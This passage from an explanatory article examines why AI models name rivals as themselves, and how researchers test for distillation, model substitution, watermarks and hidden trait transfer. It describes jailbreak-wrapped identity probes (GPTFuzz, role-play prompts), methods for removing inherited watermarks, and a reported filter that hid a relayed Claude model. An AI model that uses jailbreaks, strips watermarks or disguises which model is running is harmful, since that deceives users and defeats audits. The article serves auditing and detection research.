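| GLM-5.1 | 80.0% | 94.5% | 29.1% | 26.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 57.3% | 97.3% | 10.0% | 65.5% |

The three Chinese models identified themselves most reliably in Chinese, the language in which the American model did worst. Likewise, in the LessWrong follow-up, the Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. This pattern would make sense if each developer had written most of its identity examples in its own main language, but none of them has published enough of its identity data to confirm that.

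Identity training can also change from one version to the next. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified itself correctly in 96.6% of ZenMux's tests, but V4.1 Flash did so in only 8.4% and named OpenAI in 77.1%. Moonshot's results improved, and Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, never named a rival in 1,100 answers. A developer could achieve this improvement with better identity examples, without changing the rest of the training data.

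### Training on a rival's answers

Output distillation can transfer a model's name along with its skills. If a lab fine-tunes its own model on Claude's answers, any that begin "I'm Claude" train the model to say the same. The lab may not have wanted those answers, and could delete them if it noticed them. The Tülu data suggests that a few hundred leftover examples might be enough to teach the wrong name, at least if the lab supplied few examples of the right one.

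Many people suspect that Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of this in February 2026. In the LessWrong follow-up, about 95–100% of the wrong names given by Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and K2.5 were Claude, which points to one strong influence. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, none of which made up half. That suggests the model has no settled identity.

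A strong influence from Claude could still have come from web pages, fine-tuning examples or both. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half of its runs, while every other model in that test named its own family correctly each time. The paper suggests that models may favour the names GPT and Claude because both appear in their training data or because they were distilled from those models, but it doesn't separate the two explanations either. It's also unclear whether a wrong name is evidence of distillation at all.

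### Hidden prompts and relay services

Sometimes the name comes from the prompt. Anthropic's documentation advises developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly to add a line such as "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." A company can supply a different name in the same way. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of the Antigravity programming tool reported selecting Claude Opus and getting the answer Claude Sonnet 4. Another user replied that they had asked the same question and got "I'm Antigravity."

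Kimi can also run inside software written for Claude. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) notes that Moonshot offers an interface compatible with Anthropic's, so a user can redirect a Claude tool to Moonshot's servers by changing one address. If the tool's hidden instructions (its system prompt) call the assistant Claude, Kimi will probably use that name too. This can't explain the cases where people used no system prompt.

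Removing a system prompt can also affect what a model calls itself. Moonshot deleted K2.5's default system prompt on 29 January 2026 because it might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour, according to the changelog in the company's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Anyone who then ran the downloaded model without writing a prompt was in the "undefined area" that Moonshot's staff had described. However, Mowshowitz reports that K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude even with a system prompt.

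A reseller can also send a customer's request to a different model from the one they paid for. When Opus 4.8 first called itself Qwen, some commenters suspected relay services of passing requests to Qwen and charging for Claude. That may have happened in some cases, but Gjorgjievski cites a user who got the same answer through Anthropic's official API.

The LessWrong follow-up tried to exclude hidden prompts by sending each provider a single token, such as "hi", and checking how many tokens the provider counted. A count above about ten meant the provider had probably added instructions. Among the providers that passed this check, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter and Amazon, but significantly more often through Google's cloud service. The post doesn't identify the cause.

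## Does a wrong self-identification show that a model was distilled?

Training on a rival's answers can make a model give the rival's name, but so can web pages in its training data, too little training on its own identity, or a hidden prompt. A wrong name therefore can't prove distillation, though it can make distillation more likely. How much more likely depends on how often models give a wrong name with and without distillation.

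### How far one wrong name should move an opinion

Let $D$ be the hypothesis that a lab deliberately trained its model on a rival's answers, and $W$ the observation that the model gives the rival's name. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $D$ after seeing $W$:

$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W \mid D)\,P(D) + P(W \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the test, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab used the rival's answers. The observer expects the model to give the rival's name with a probability of 50% if the lab did so, and 30% if it didn't:

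$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.15}{0.36} \approx 42\%$$

The wrong name raises the probability of distillation from 30% to 42%, so distillation is still less likely than not. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the chance that a distilled model gives the wrong name and the chance that a model that wasn't distilled does, here 50 to 30, or about 1.7. If the two chances were equal, the wrong name wouldn't change the probability of distillation.

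Nobody has properly measured how often distilled and undistilled models give another model's name, because labs rarely disclose whether they trained on rivals' answers. The chance for an undistilled model is probably not small, since over a third of the 102 models in *Some models don’t identify with their official name* did so at least once. Contamination makes a wrong name weak evidence of distillation, because a lab that scrapes a web page containing "I'm Claude" gets the same training example as one that collects the sentence from Claude itself.

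The starting probability matters just as much, so two people who agree on how strongly a wrong name suggests distillation can still disagree about whether the lab distilled another model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) starts from the view that most leading models "may already have been distilled from each other". Someone who agrees might begin at 70%, and the wrong name would raise that to 80%. The same evidence would take someone who begins at 10% to only 16%.

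### What makes the evidence stronger or weaker

A single slip in hundreds of answers is weak evidence, because many models make one. Fewer models give the same rival's name repeatedly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of models trained on a rival's answers did this and only 2% of other models did. The ratio would be 10, and the observer's estimate of the probability that the model was distilled would rise from 30% to 81%.

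The wording of the prompt also matters. Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude in reply to "hi", which doesn't mention any model. "Are you Claude?" is a weaker test because a model may just agree. To allow for this, *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked this kind of question about ten real assistants, skipping each model's own family, and about three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. If a model says yes to Cobalt as readily as to Claude, its yes to Claude is weak evidence of distillation.

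Getting the same wrong name in several languages makes it less likely that web text in one language is the cause. But the answers aren't independent evidence, since one gap in identity training could affect every language. Repeating the question within a conversation adds even less, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is continuing. Li and colleagues cite a case where Google's Bard, asked in Chinese, said that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. Bard stuck to this when the user switched to English, though Google had no obvious reason to distill Baidu's model.

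A model that is guessing will often say ChatGPT or Claude, so a less popular name would be stronger evidence, unless the language of the prompt explains it. *Know Thyself?* asked ten models to identify which model had written a text, and their answers heavily favoured the GPT and Claude families. In ZenMux's data, other companies' models claimed to be OpenAI's 1,537 times more often than OpenAI's models claimed to be someone else's. The equivalent figures were 1,141 for Anthropic and 190 for Qwen.

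A wrong self-identification can be stronger evidence of distillation when the model also shares the rival's habits. Claude's fame alone is less likely to explain why a model both calls itself Claude and refuses requests in Claude's characteristic wording.

### Why a correct name clears nobody

In the invented example, the probability of distillation would fall from 30% to 23% if the model gave its correct name. The drop should be smaller if the lab took care to hide its source, because it could use a simple text search to delete every answer containing "Claude" or "Anthropic".

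The lab may never have collected such answers. To study what students pick up from their teachers, *Imprinting* (2026) built its training data from a pool of 16,364 science and mathematics questions, keeping one correct worked solution per question from each teacher. A worked solution to a physics problem is unlikely to include the teacher's name. A lab that wanted a rival's reasoning skills could collect the same kind of data and get no identity statements.

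Identity training can also hide a wrong name. Spark and Kimi stopped naming rivals in reply to plain questions, which showed that their developers had fixed the answers but left open where the rest of the training data came from.

### An attempt to measure distillation

In January 2025, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to use such slips to measure distillation in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They proposed two scores, one based on identity and one on the similarity of answers.

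For the Identity Consistency Evaluation (ICE), the researchers first wrote down the true facts about each model, such as its name, maker and country. They then asked the model about its developers, partners, industry, technology and location. Each question came wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. A program called GPTFuzz generated new jailbreaks from 50 seed prompts, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Prompts that produced a wrong answer went back into the pool for later rounds. The score is the share of attempts that succeeded, under one of three rules:

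- The loose score counts any answer that contradicts the facts.
- The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims another known identity. The judge's instructions list only OpenAI, Anthropic, ChatGPT and Claude, so a model that called itself Gemini would not count.
- The hard score also requires that the prompt contain no identity-related keywords, so that the model can't have taken the name from the question.

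The researchers checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand. They agreed with it on 78–90% of the slips it had counted under the loose rule and 96–100% of those it had counted under the strict rule.

Of the eight chat models tested with ICE, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 slipped most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro hardly slipped. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose rule, 0.25 on the strict rule and 0.07 on the hard rule. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, had similar scores of 0.44, 0.29 and 0.05.

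The Response Similarity Evaluation (RSE) compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, regardless of what the model calls itself. The questions cover general tasks, mathematics and everyday chat, and another model rates how similar the answers are in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar).

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 |
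| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models show high degrees of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

### Does a slip under a jailbreak measure distillation?

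A model whose teacher is known provides a good check on ICE. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained heavily on GPT outputs, and Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed to learn from them. It should therefore have scored near the top on ICE, but it didn't. When pressed, it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. The researchers attribute this to careful curation of Phi-4's identity data.

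The strict scores for models before and after fine-tuning point the same way:

| Model | After pre-training only | After fine-tuning for chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as more distillation in the pre-trained models. But each chat model starts from the pre-trained model's weights, so it has learned from all the text that model did. Fine-tuning can teach a model to give the right name without making it any less distilled. The pre-trained 70B Llama model also had a higher strict score than DeepSeek-V3, yet its chat version is the least similar to GPT-4o in the RSE table. Lee and colleagues suggest contamination as the explanation for Qwen2.5's slips.

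Jailbreaks make the scores harder to interpret, because many of them ask the model to play a character, and some of the counted slips were lines spoken by a character called ChatGPT. The hard score is meant to exclude such prompts, and DeepSeek-V3's hard score was almost three-quarters lower than its strict score. Models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, so Claude's near-zero score might mean that it learned little from rivals, or just that GPTFuzz couldn't jailbreak it.

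RSE has a different weakness, which is that good answers to the same question tend to look alike. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on their own evaluation data. The model's similarity score on one question set rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This shows that the score rises when a student memorises a teacher's answers to the test questions, but not that a model with a high score must have had a teacher.

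The paper's data contain a better test. DeepSeek openly distilled six small models from R1, and on the mathematics questions they scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to R1. On the same questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.31 for similarity to GPT-4o. Long reasoning answers may be harder to match, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a measure of distillation should not rate openly distilled models so far below one that the paper puts among the least distilled. Finlayson (2026) makes the general point that "similarity is not provenance" in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture at the University of Southern California.

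### STEMMA

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) replaced the automated jailbreaks with 12 handwritten prompts, three of which include an image. One asks the model how a museum label about it would begin. Another casts the user as a film detective who must dramatically name the organisation behind the model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash conducts the conversation and asks up to three increasingly direct follow-ups if the target model evades the question.

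Gemini 3.1 Pro then classifies each whole conversation as one of four types: a correct identity, a direct wrong claim, an indirect wrong claim, or no clear identity. The strict rate is the share of conversations with a direct wrong claim, and the lenient rate also includes indirect ones. Each prompt ran ten times, for a total of 120 conversations per model, or 90 for models that can't process images.

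These are some of the results for the 16 models. The lenient rates for Qwen3.6-Plus and both Kimi models are averages of the results published for each prompt.

| Model | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B never or almost never misidentified themselves. The models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their maker.

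The results depend heavily on the prompt. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite made a direct wrong claim in every conversation that began with a user who had forgotten which model they were subscribed to, but never did so with seven other prompts. With the detective-story prompt, Qwen3.5-Plus never made a direct wrong claim but always made an indirect one. A writer might well name a famous AI company in a detective story, so the lenient rate partly measures how readily a model follows a fictional premise.

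The differences between versions are also hard to explain if distillation is the main cause. Kimi's strict rate fell from 61% to 11% in one release, and Qwen's from 74% to 14%. If distillation were the cause, both companies would have had to remove rivals' text from their training at about the same time. Krishna and Jain instead suggest stronger identity alignment, which is a simpler explanation. Kimi K2.6's remaining 11% shows that adversarial prompts can bring out wrong names that plain questions no longer do.

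Krishna and Jain call their results correlative and not concrete evidence. They found the judge inconsistent in separating direct from indirect claims, and they collected no human verdicts. The published table of results by prompt also seems to contain an error, since the strict figures for MiniMax-M2.7 are identical to those for Google's Gemma 4 and include scores for image prompts, which MiniMax-M2.7 can't process. Most importantly, the study did not include a pair of models known to be teacher and student, so we can't learn from it how often a high rate goes with distillation.

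### Distillation or only contamination?

Lee and colleagues treat a wrong name as something a student model accidentally inherits from its teacher, and Krishna and Jain think their results point towards potential distillation. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Qwen-Max. About 32% of its strict slips involved Claude, and in these it often refused to play the character in the jailbreak, then introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in very similar words. Role-play can't explain the wrong name in these cases, because the model gave it while refusing to play a role. Lee and colleagues infer that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training.

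Li and colleagues instead attribute the mistakes to hallucination, while iFlytek and Moonshot blamed public web data. The pattern of errors is good evidence for these explanations. American models have identified themselves as Chinese rivals, many mistakes occur in only one language, and pre-trained models from several companies make them before any fine-tuning on chosen answers. But a particular model that makes these mistakes could still have been distilled.

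Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the training data. Contamination and weak identity training are enough to explain an occasional wrong name from most models. For a model like Qwen-Max or Kimi K2.5, with one dominant rival, a wrong name is a reasonable ground to suspect distillation and examine style, watermarks and weights, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model was distilled.

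### Reflection 70B and the suspicion of a hidden rival

A wrong name can also raise the suspicion that a company is passing its customers' requests to a rival's model and has trained nothing comparable itself. The best-known case began on 5 September 2024, when Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B. He said he had fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. Other people couldn't reproduce its benchmark scores with the published weights, and Shumer blamed a faulty upload. He also gave some testers access to a private API, which did better, but The Decoder reports that they couldn't confirm which model they were using.

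On 8 September, an X user wrote that the API was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt, and that its operators were "disguising it by filtering out the string 'claude'" (quoted in Finlayson's lecture). If so, asking for the name would have been useless once the filter was on. Testers had other evidence, and a Hugging Face thread, gileneo's *Report*, mentions the system message, a particular tag and how the service split text into tokens. Tokenisation helps identify the model because Claude and Llama split the same text differently, and a filter on names doesn't change that.

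About a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the API, published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024), he reproduced some of the Claude-like behaviour but denied using Claude's API or filtering any words. He also released weights, data and code. A bug had inflated some scores, and the model's MATH benchmark score fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

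One sceptic pointed out that a month was long enough to fine-tune a new model that would sometimes call itself Claude, which would make the earlier answers look innocent. Another found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the released data, which suggested that ChatGPT had written much of it. The name "Claude" could therefore have appeared because the server relayed prompts to Claude, because the model was trained on Claude's text, or because a model was built afterwards to support an alibi. Nobody outside could inspect the original server, so the post-mortem couldn't settle which model had run on it in September.

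### Better tests for a substituted model

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to audit a paid service. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models about their identity 500 times each. The answers gave at most a model family and a developer, so they couldn't expose a provider that served a smaller or compressed version of the same model. Adding a system prompt that called the model LLaMA sharply reduced correct answers from Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. A dishonest provider could also recognise "What model are you?" and send only that question to the advertised model.

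Text classifiers, which learn to recognise a model's writing, do better on ordinary answers. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, they told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But they did no better than chance at telling a model from a version of itself stored in fewer bits.

Fingerprinting programs send a model carefully chosen questions and compare its answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one called LLMmap to test 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, 24 honest offerings would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

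Identifying the substitute is harder. LLMmap matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest. A model that small would be unlikely to do so well. LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry in its library because the true model wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.

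Another approach is to compare the distribution of a service's answers with that of a trusted copy. Model equality testing checks how often the two sets of answers have the same tokens in the same places. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, it was right 88% of the time but missed 19% of substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that ranks a service's answer among answers from a local copy. If the models are the same, the answer should be equally likely to have any rank.

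These tests struggle when a provider substitutes only some answers. The newest method, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes in *API-TAIL* (2026), is designed for that case. It runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each token of the service's answer is to it. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the surprise that the model would expect there on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the score for a whole answer is:

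$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres them. It then flags the service if too many answers still score above 3.

When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, *API-TAIL* detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged each of the 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In the settings where the company also tried model equality testing and the rank-based test, both missed the same level of substitution every time. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

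The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it to check a service that claims to run Claude or GPT. In the Reflection case, the published weights were in dispute, so testers had no agreed reference for the advertised model. They could still have compared the private API's answers with those from Anthropic's official API, since the accusation named a specific Claude model. Such a comparison can distinguish a relay from a student better than the name a model gives itself, because a relay should reproduce Claude's whole distribution of answers, while a student's will usually differ somewhere.

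## What other traces does a teacher model leave in its student?

A teacher's name is easy to delete from training data, but its sentence patterns, or a watermark hidden in its word choices, are much harder to find and remove. Researchers have built tests for these traces. Some work from ordinary answers, while others need the student's token probabilities, its weights or the teacher's private records.

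### Writing style

In March 2025, Copyleaks (2025), a company that sells AI-text detection, announced that 74.2% of the texts it had collected from DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's style. It had trained three classifiers on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and it counted a match only when all three agreed. This is weak evidence that R1 learned from OpenAI's models. The company's false-positive rate of 0.04% is for single texts, and by the same standard every R1 match was a false positive, since R1 had written the text. The rate doesn't measure how often a model that never learned from OpenAI's models would write like them. The test also missed Microsoft's Phi-4, which is known to have learned from GPT models. The classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, and Copyleaks concluded that Microsoft had trained it independently.

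In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Similarity in wording was almost no help, but grammar worked better. They replaced each word with its part of speech, took the 50 most common four-word sequences of these, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by them. On the students' text, it identified the correct teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. (Some figures in the paper's text differ from its table by up to eight points.) The classifier always picks one of the five candidates, so it would name a teacher even for a model that had none.

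A newer test called SCOUT can decline to answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed it to need only text:

1. Put the same questions to the suspect and to every candidate teacher.
2. Count the part-of-speech sequences in each answer, and average each candidate's counts into a profile. Drop the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates.
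3. Measure the distance $\delta_i(T)$ between the suspect's answer to question $i$ and the profile of candidate $T$.
4. Subtract $\mu_i(T)$, the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and divide by $\sigma(T)$, the spread of those distances.

$$Z(T) = \frac{1}{N\,\sigma(T)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\delta_i(T) - \mu_i(T)\right]$$

The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the most likely teacher, but SCOUT identifies it as the teacher only if its $Z$ is far enough below the second-lowest. Step 4 corrects for candidates whose style is close to every model's.

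SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversations. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT didn't flag any other model. But with only 19 cases, a test that wrongly flagged one model in seven would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

SCOUT also identified R1 as the teacher of 12 public models that other groups had built from DeepSeek's distilled models. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without new R1 text. The part-of-speech classifier identified R1 as the teacher of nine of the same 12 models when it used one set of mathematics questions, but only one when it used conversational questions. Jang and colleagues found that additional fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation.

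### Which models write like GPT or Claude?

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested the style of widely used models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. Their program, ATLAS, tunes a language model separately to predict GPT's, Claude's and Gemini's writing. It then assigns each text to the family whose version predicts it best, after adjusting for how well that version predicts text from unrelated models. They also tried it on six public models with documented teachers, and the right family came first every time. These are some of the results:

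| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Matches none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, distilled from Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
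| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

The first three shares cover all of a model's texts, because ATLAS must assign each text to a family. The last column gives the share of texts that no tuned version predicts better than the untuned model does.

Ko and colleagues describe the results for deployed models as resemblance and don't claim that any of them was distilled. That caution is justified because ATLAS was trained on one older version of each family, and its errors on newer versions aren't random. In a harder trial with five families, newer models and unfamiliar topics, its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 74.3%, and it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Recent models may write more like Claude than older ones did, even if they weren't distilled from it.

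Falcon3 and IBM's Granite 3.0 have no reported teacher among the three families, and they mostly matched none of them. This supports the test, but both are small models from 2024, and two models are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

### Watermarks that survive training

A teacher's owner can also plant a trace deliberately. In one common kind of watermark, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to select a "green list", perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary. It slightly raises the probability of those tokens, then makes a new list for the next position. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

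Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student can inherit a weak form of this bias. They fine-tuned Llama 1 on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers written by Llama 2, and varied the watermarked share. To test a student with open weights, the teacher's owner runs watermarked text through it and checks at each position whether the student's predicted token is on the green list. The owner skips combinations of tokens that have already come up, because the student might only be repeating earlier text.

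If $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary and the owner scores $N$ predictions, a student that never saw the watermark should produce about $\gamma N$ green tokens. For an observed count $G$, the distance from that expectation in standard deviations is roughly:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions with $\gamma = 0.25$, so a student that wasn't trained on the teacher's watermarked text should give about 56,250 green tokens. A count of about 57,130, or 25.4%, would have a p-value of $10^{-5}$, which is the probability that such a student would score at least that high. The owner can therefore detect a very small bias by scoring enough tokens.

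The test gets stronger if the owner also kept the answers that the student's developer collected:

| Access to the student | Owner kept the answers | Owner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | $p < 10^{-30}$ with 1% of the data watermarked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 5% |
| Text only | $p < 10^{-10}$ with 1% | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 10% |

Skipping the repeats was essential. When the text-only test counted them, it gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text. Skipping them raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model. An auditor who counts repeats could therefore accuse an innocent lab on what looks like overwhelming evidence.

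Later work has made the inherited mark stronger. The ordinary watermark raises all green tokens equally, including ones that a student is unlikely to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the unknown student to choose better. If the stand-in gives token $t$ a probability of $q_t$, and all green tokens together a probability of $L$, the adjustment to that token's score is proportional to:

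$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t\,(1 - L) & \text{if } t \text{ is green} \\ -q_t\,L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This concentrates the change on tokens the student would probably use anyway. In an example on school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01. An owner who tested 100 innocent models at a threshold of 0.01 would still expect one false accusation.

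A student's developer can also weaken or remove the mark. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the result from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, eliminated inherited watermarks completely, either by targeted paraphrasing of the training text or by neutralising the bias as the student generates text. The second method also preserved what the student had learned.

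A positive result from a sound watermark test is still the strongest evidence that text alone can give about a particular teacher. It shows that the teacher's text reached the training data, but not whether the lab collected it directly from the teacher or from web pages. Outsiders also can't repeat the test without the secret key, and that includes any test behind US officials' claim to have found watermarks in Chinese models.

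### Testing for the teacher's answers in the training data

Most teachers' answers have no watermark, but an auditor can still try membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text by measuring how well the model predicts it. However, a model also predicts simple or conventional text well when it was not trained on it. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found existing methods ineffective for distillation data. It proposes measuring how far the probabilities of tokens generated by the suspect model deviate from a high reference value. This method requires token probabilities and a set of suspected training examples, and it works less well for pre-training data.

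The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* doesn't need the original training examples. It compares the suspect with an earlier checkpoint from the same line of models. The auditor collects each candidate teacher's answers to public questions and measures the average surprise per token, first for the suspect ($\ell_S$) and then for the earlier checkpoint ($\ell_R$). The score for each answer is:

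$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

A high score means the teacher's answers became more predictable between the two versions. For students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, the suspect's surprise alone never identified the right teacher, while the corrected score always did. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first.

Deciding whether there was any teacher at all is harder. The auditor has to set a threshold for how far the best candidate must lead, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. In the controlled trials, the method detected 13 of 19 students. With the true teacher removed from the list, it made no false accusations when the threshold was set using other students of that teacher, but made five out of 19 when it wasn't. Jang and colleagues, who compared the method with their own, found more false accusations for students trained on mathematics,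 with three and ten out of 19, respectively.

The method has two further practical limits. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the share of its students they traced correctly fell from 100% to zero. Many commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, so the method can't be used on some of the most interesting teachers. The auditor also needs a checkpoint from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used one that had already learned from R1, the method recognised at most three of the 12 later models.

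The same paper reports an accidental watermark. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do, so o1's text should become less predictable to a student of o1 when plain codes replace those characters. Surprise, the measure of unpredictability, rose by 0.057–0.073 for four known students and by at most 0.037 for nine models that probably had no such teacher. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose by 0.94, more than ten times the increase for any known student. This may mean that R1 learned from o1, but such a large increase could also mean that the much older DeepSeek model used as the reference was a poor choice.

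*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for open-weights models that needs only the student's weights and access to the teacher's API. The test creates its own inputs, so the auditor needs no training data. It improved on earlier methods by 20–71%, but this was on image classifiers and image generators, so the result may not carry over to language models.

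### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from its teacher that a reader wouldn't see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment, in which a teacher told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

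Deleting every mention of the teacher wouldn't remove the trait, so it would be a good test for distillation if it passed between any two models. But Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Two copies of one model start with the same weights, so training on the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in the direction that the teacher's had moved. The same numbers don't have this effect on a model with different weights. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot each train their own base models, so we shouldn't expect the effect between them, and its absence wouldn't be evidence for or against distillation.

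The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Its researchers used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Similar weights and the Pangu dispute

In output distillation, the student keeps its own weights. A close match between two models' weights therefore suggests that one developer copied the other's model or continued training it, rather than distilled it.

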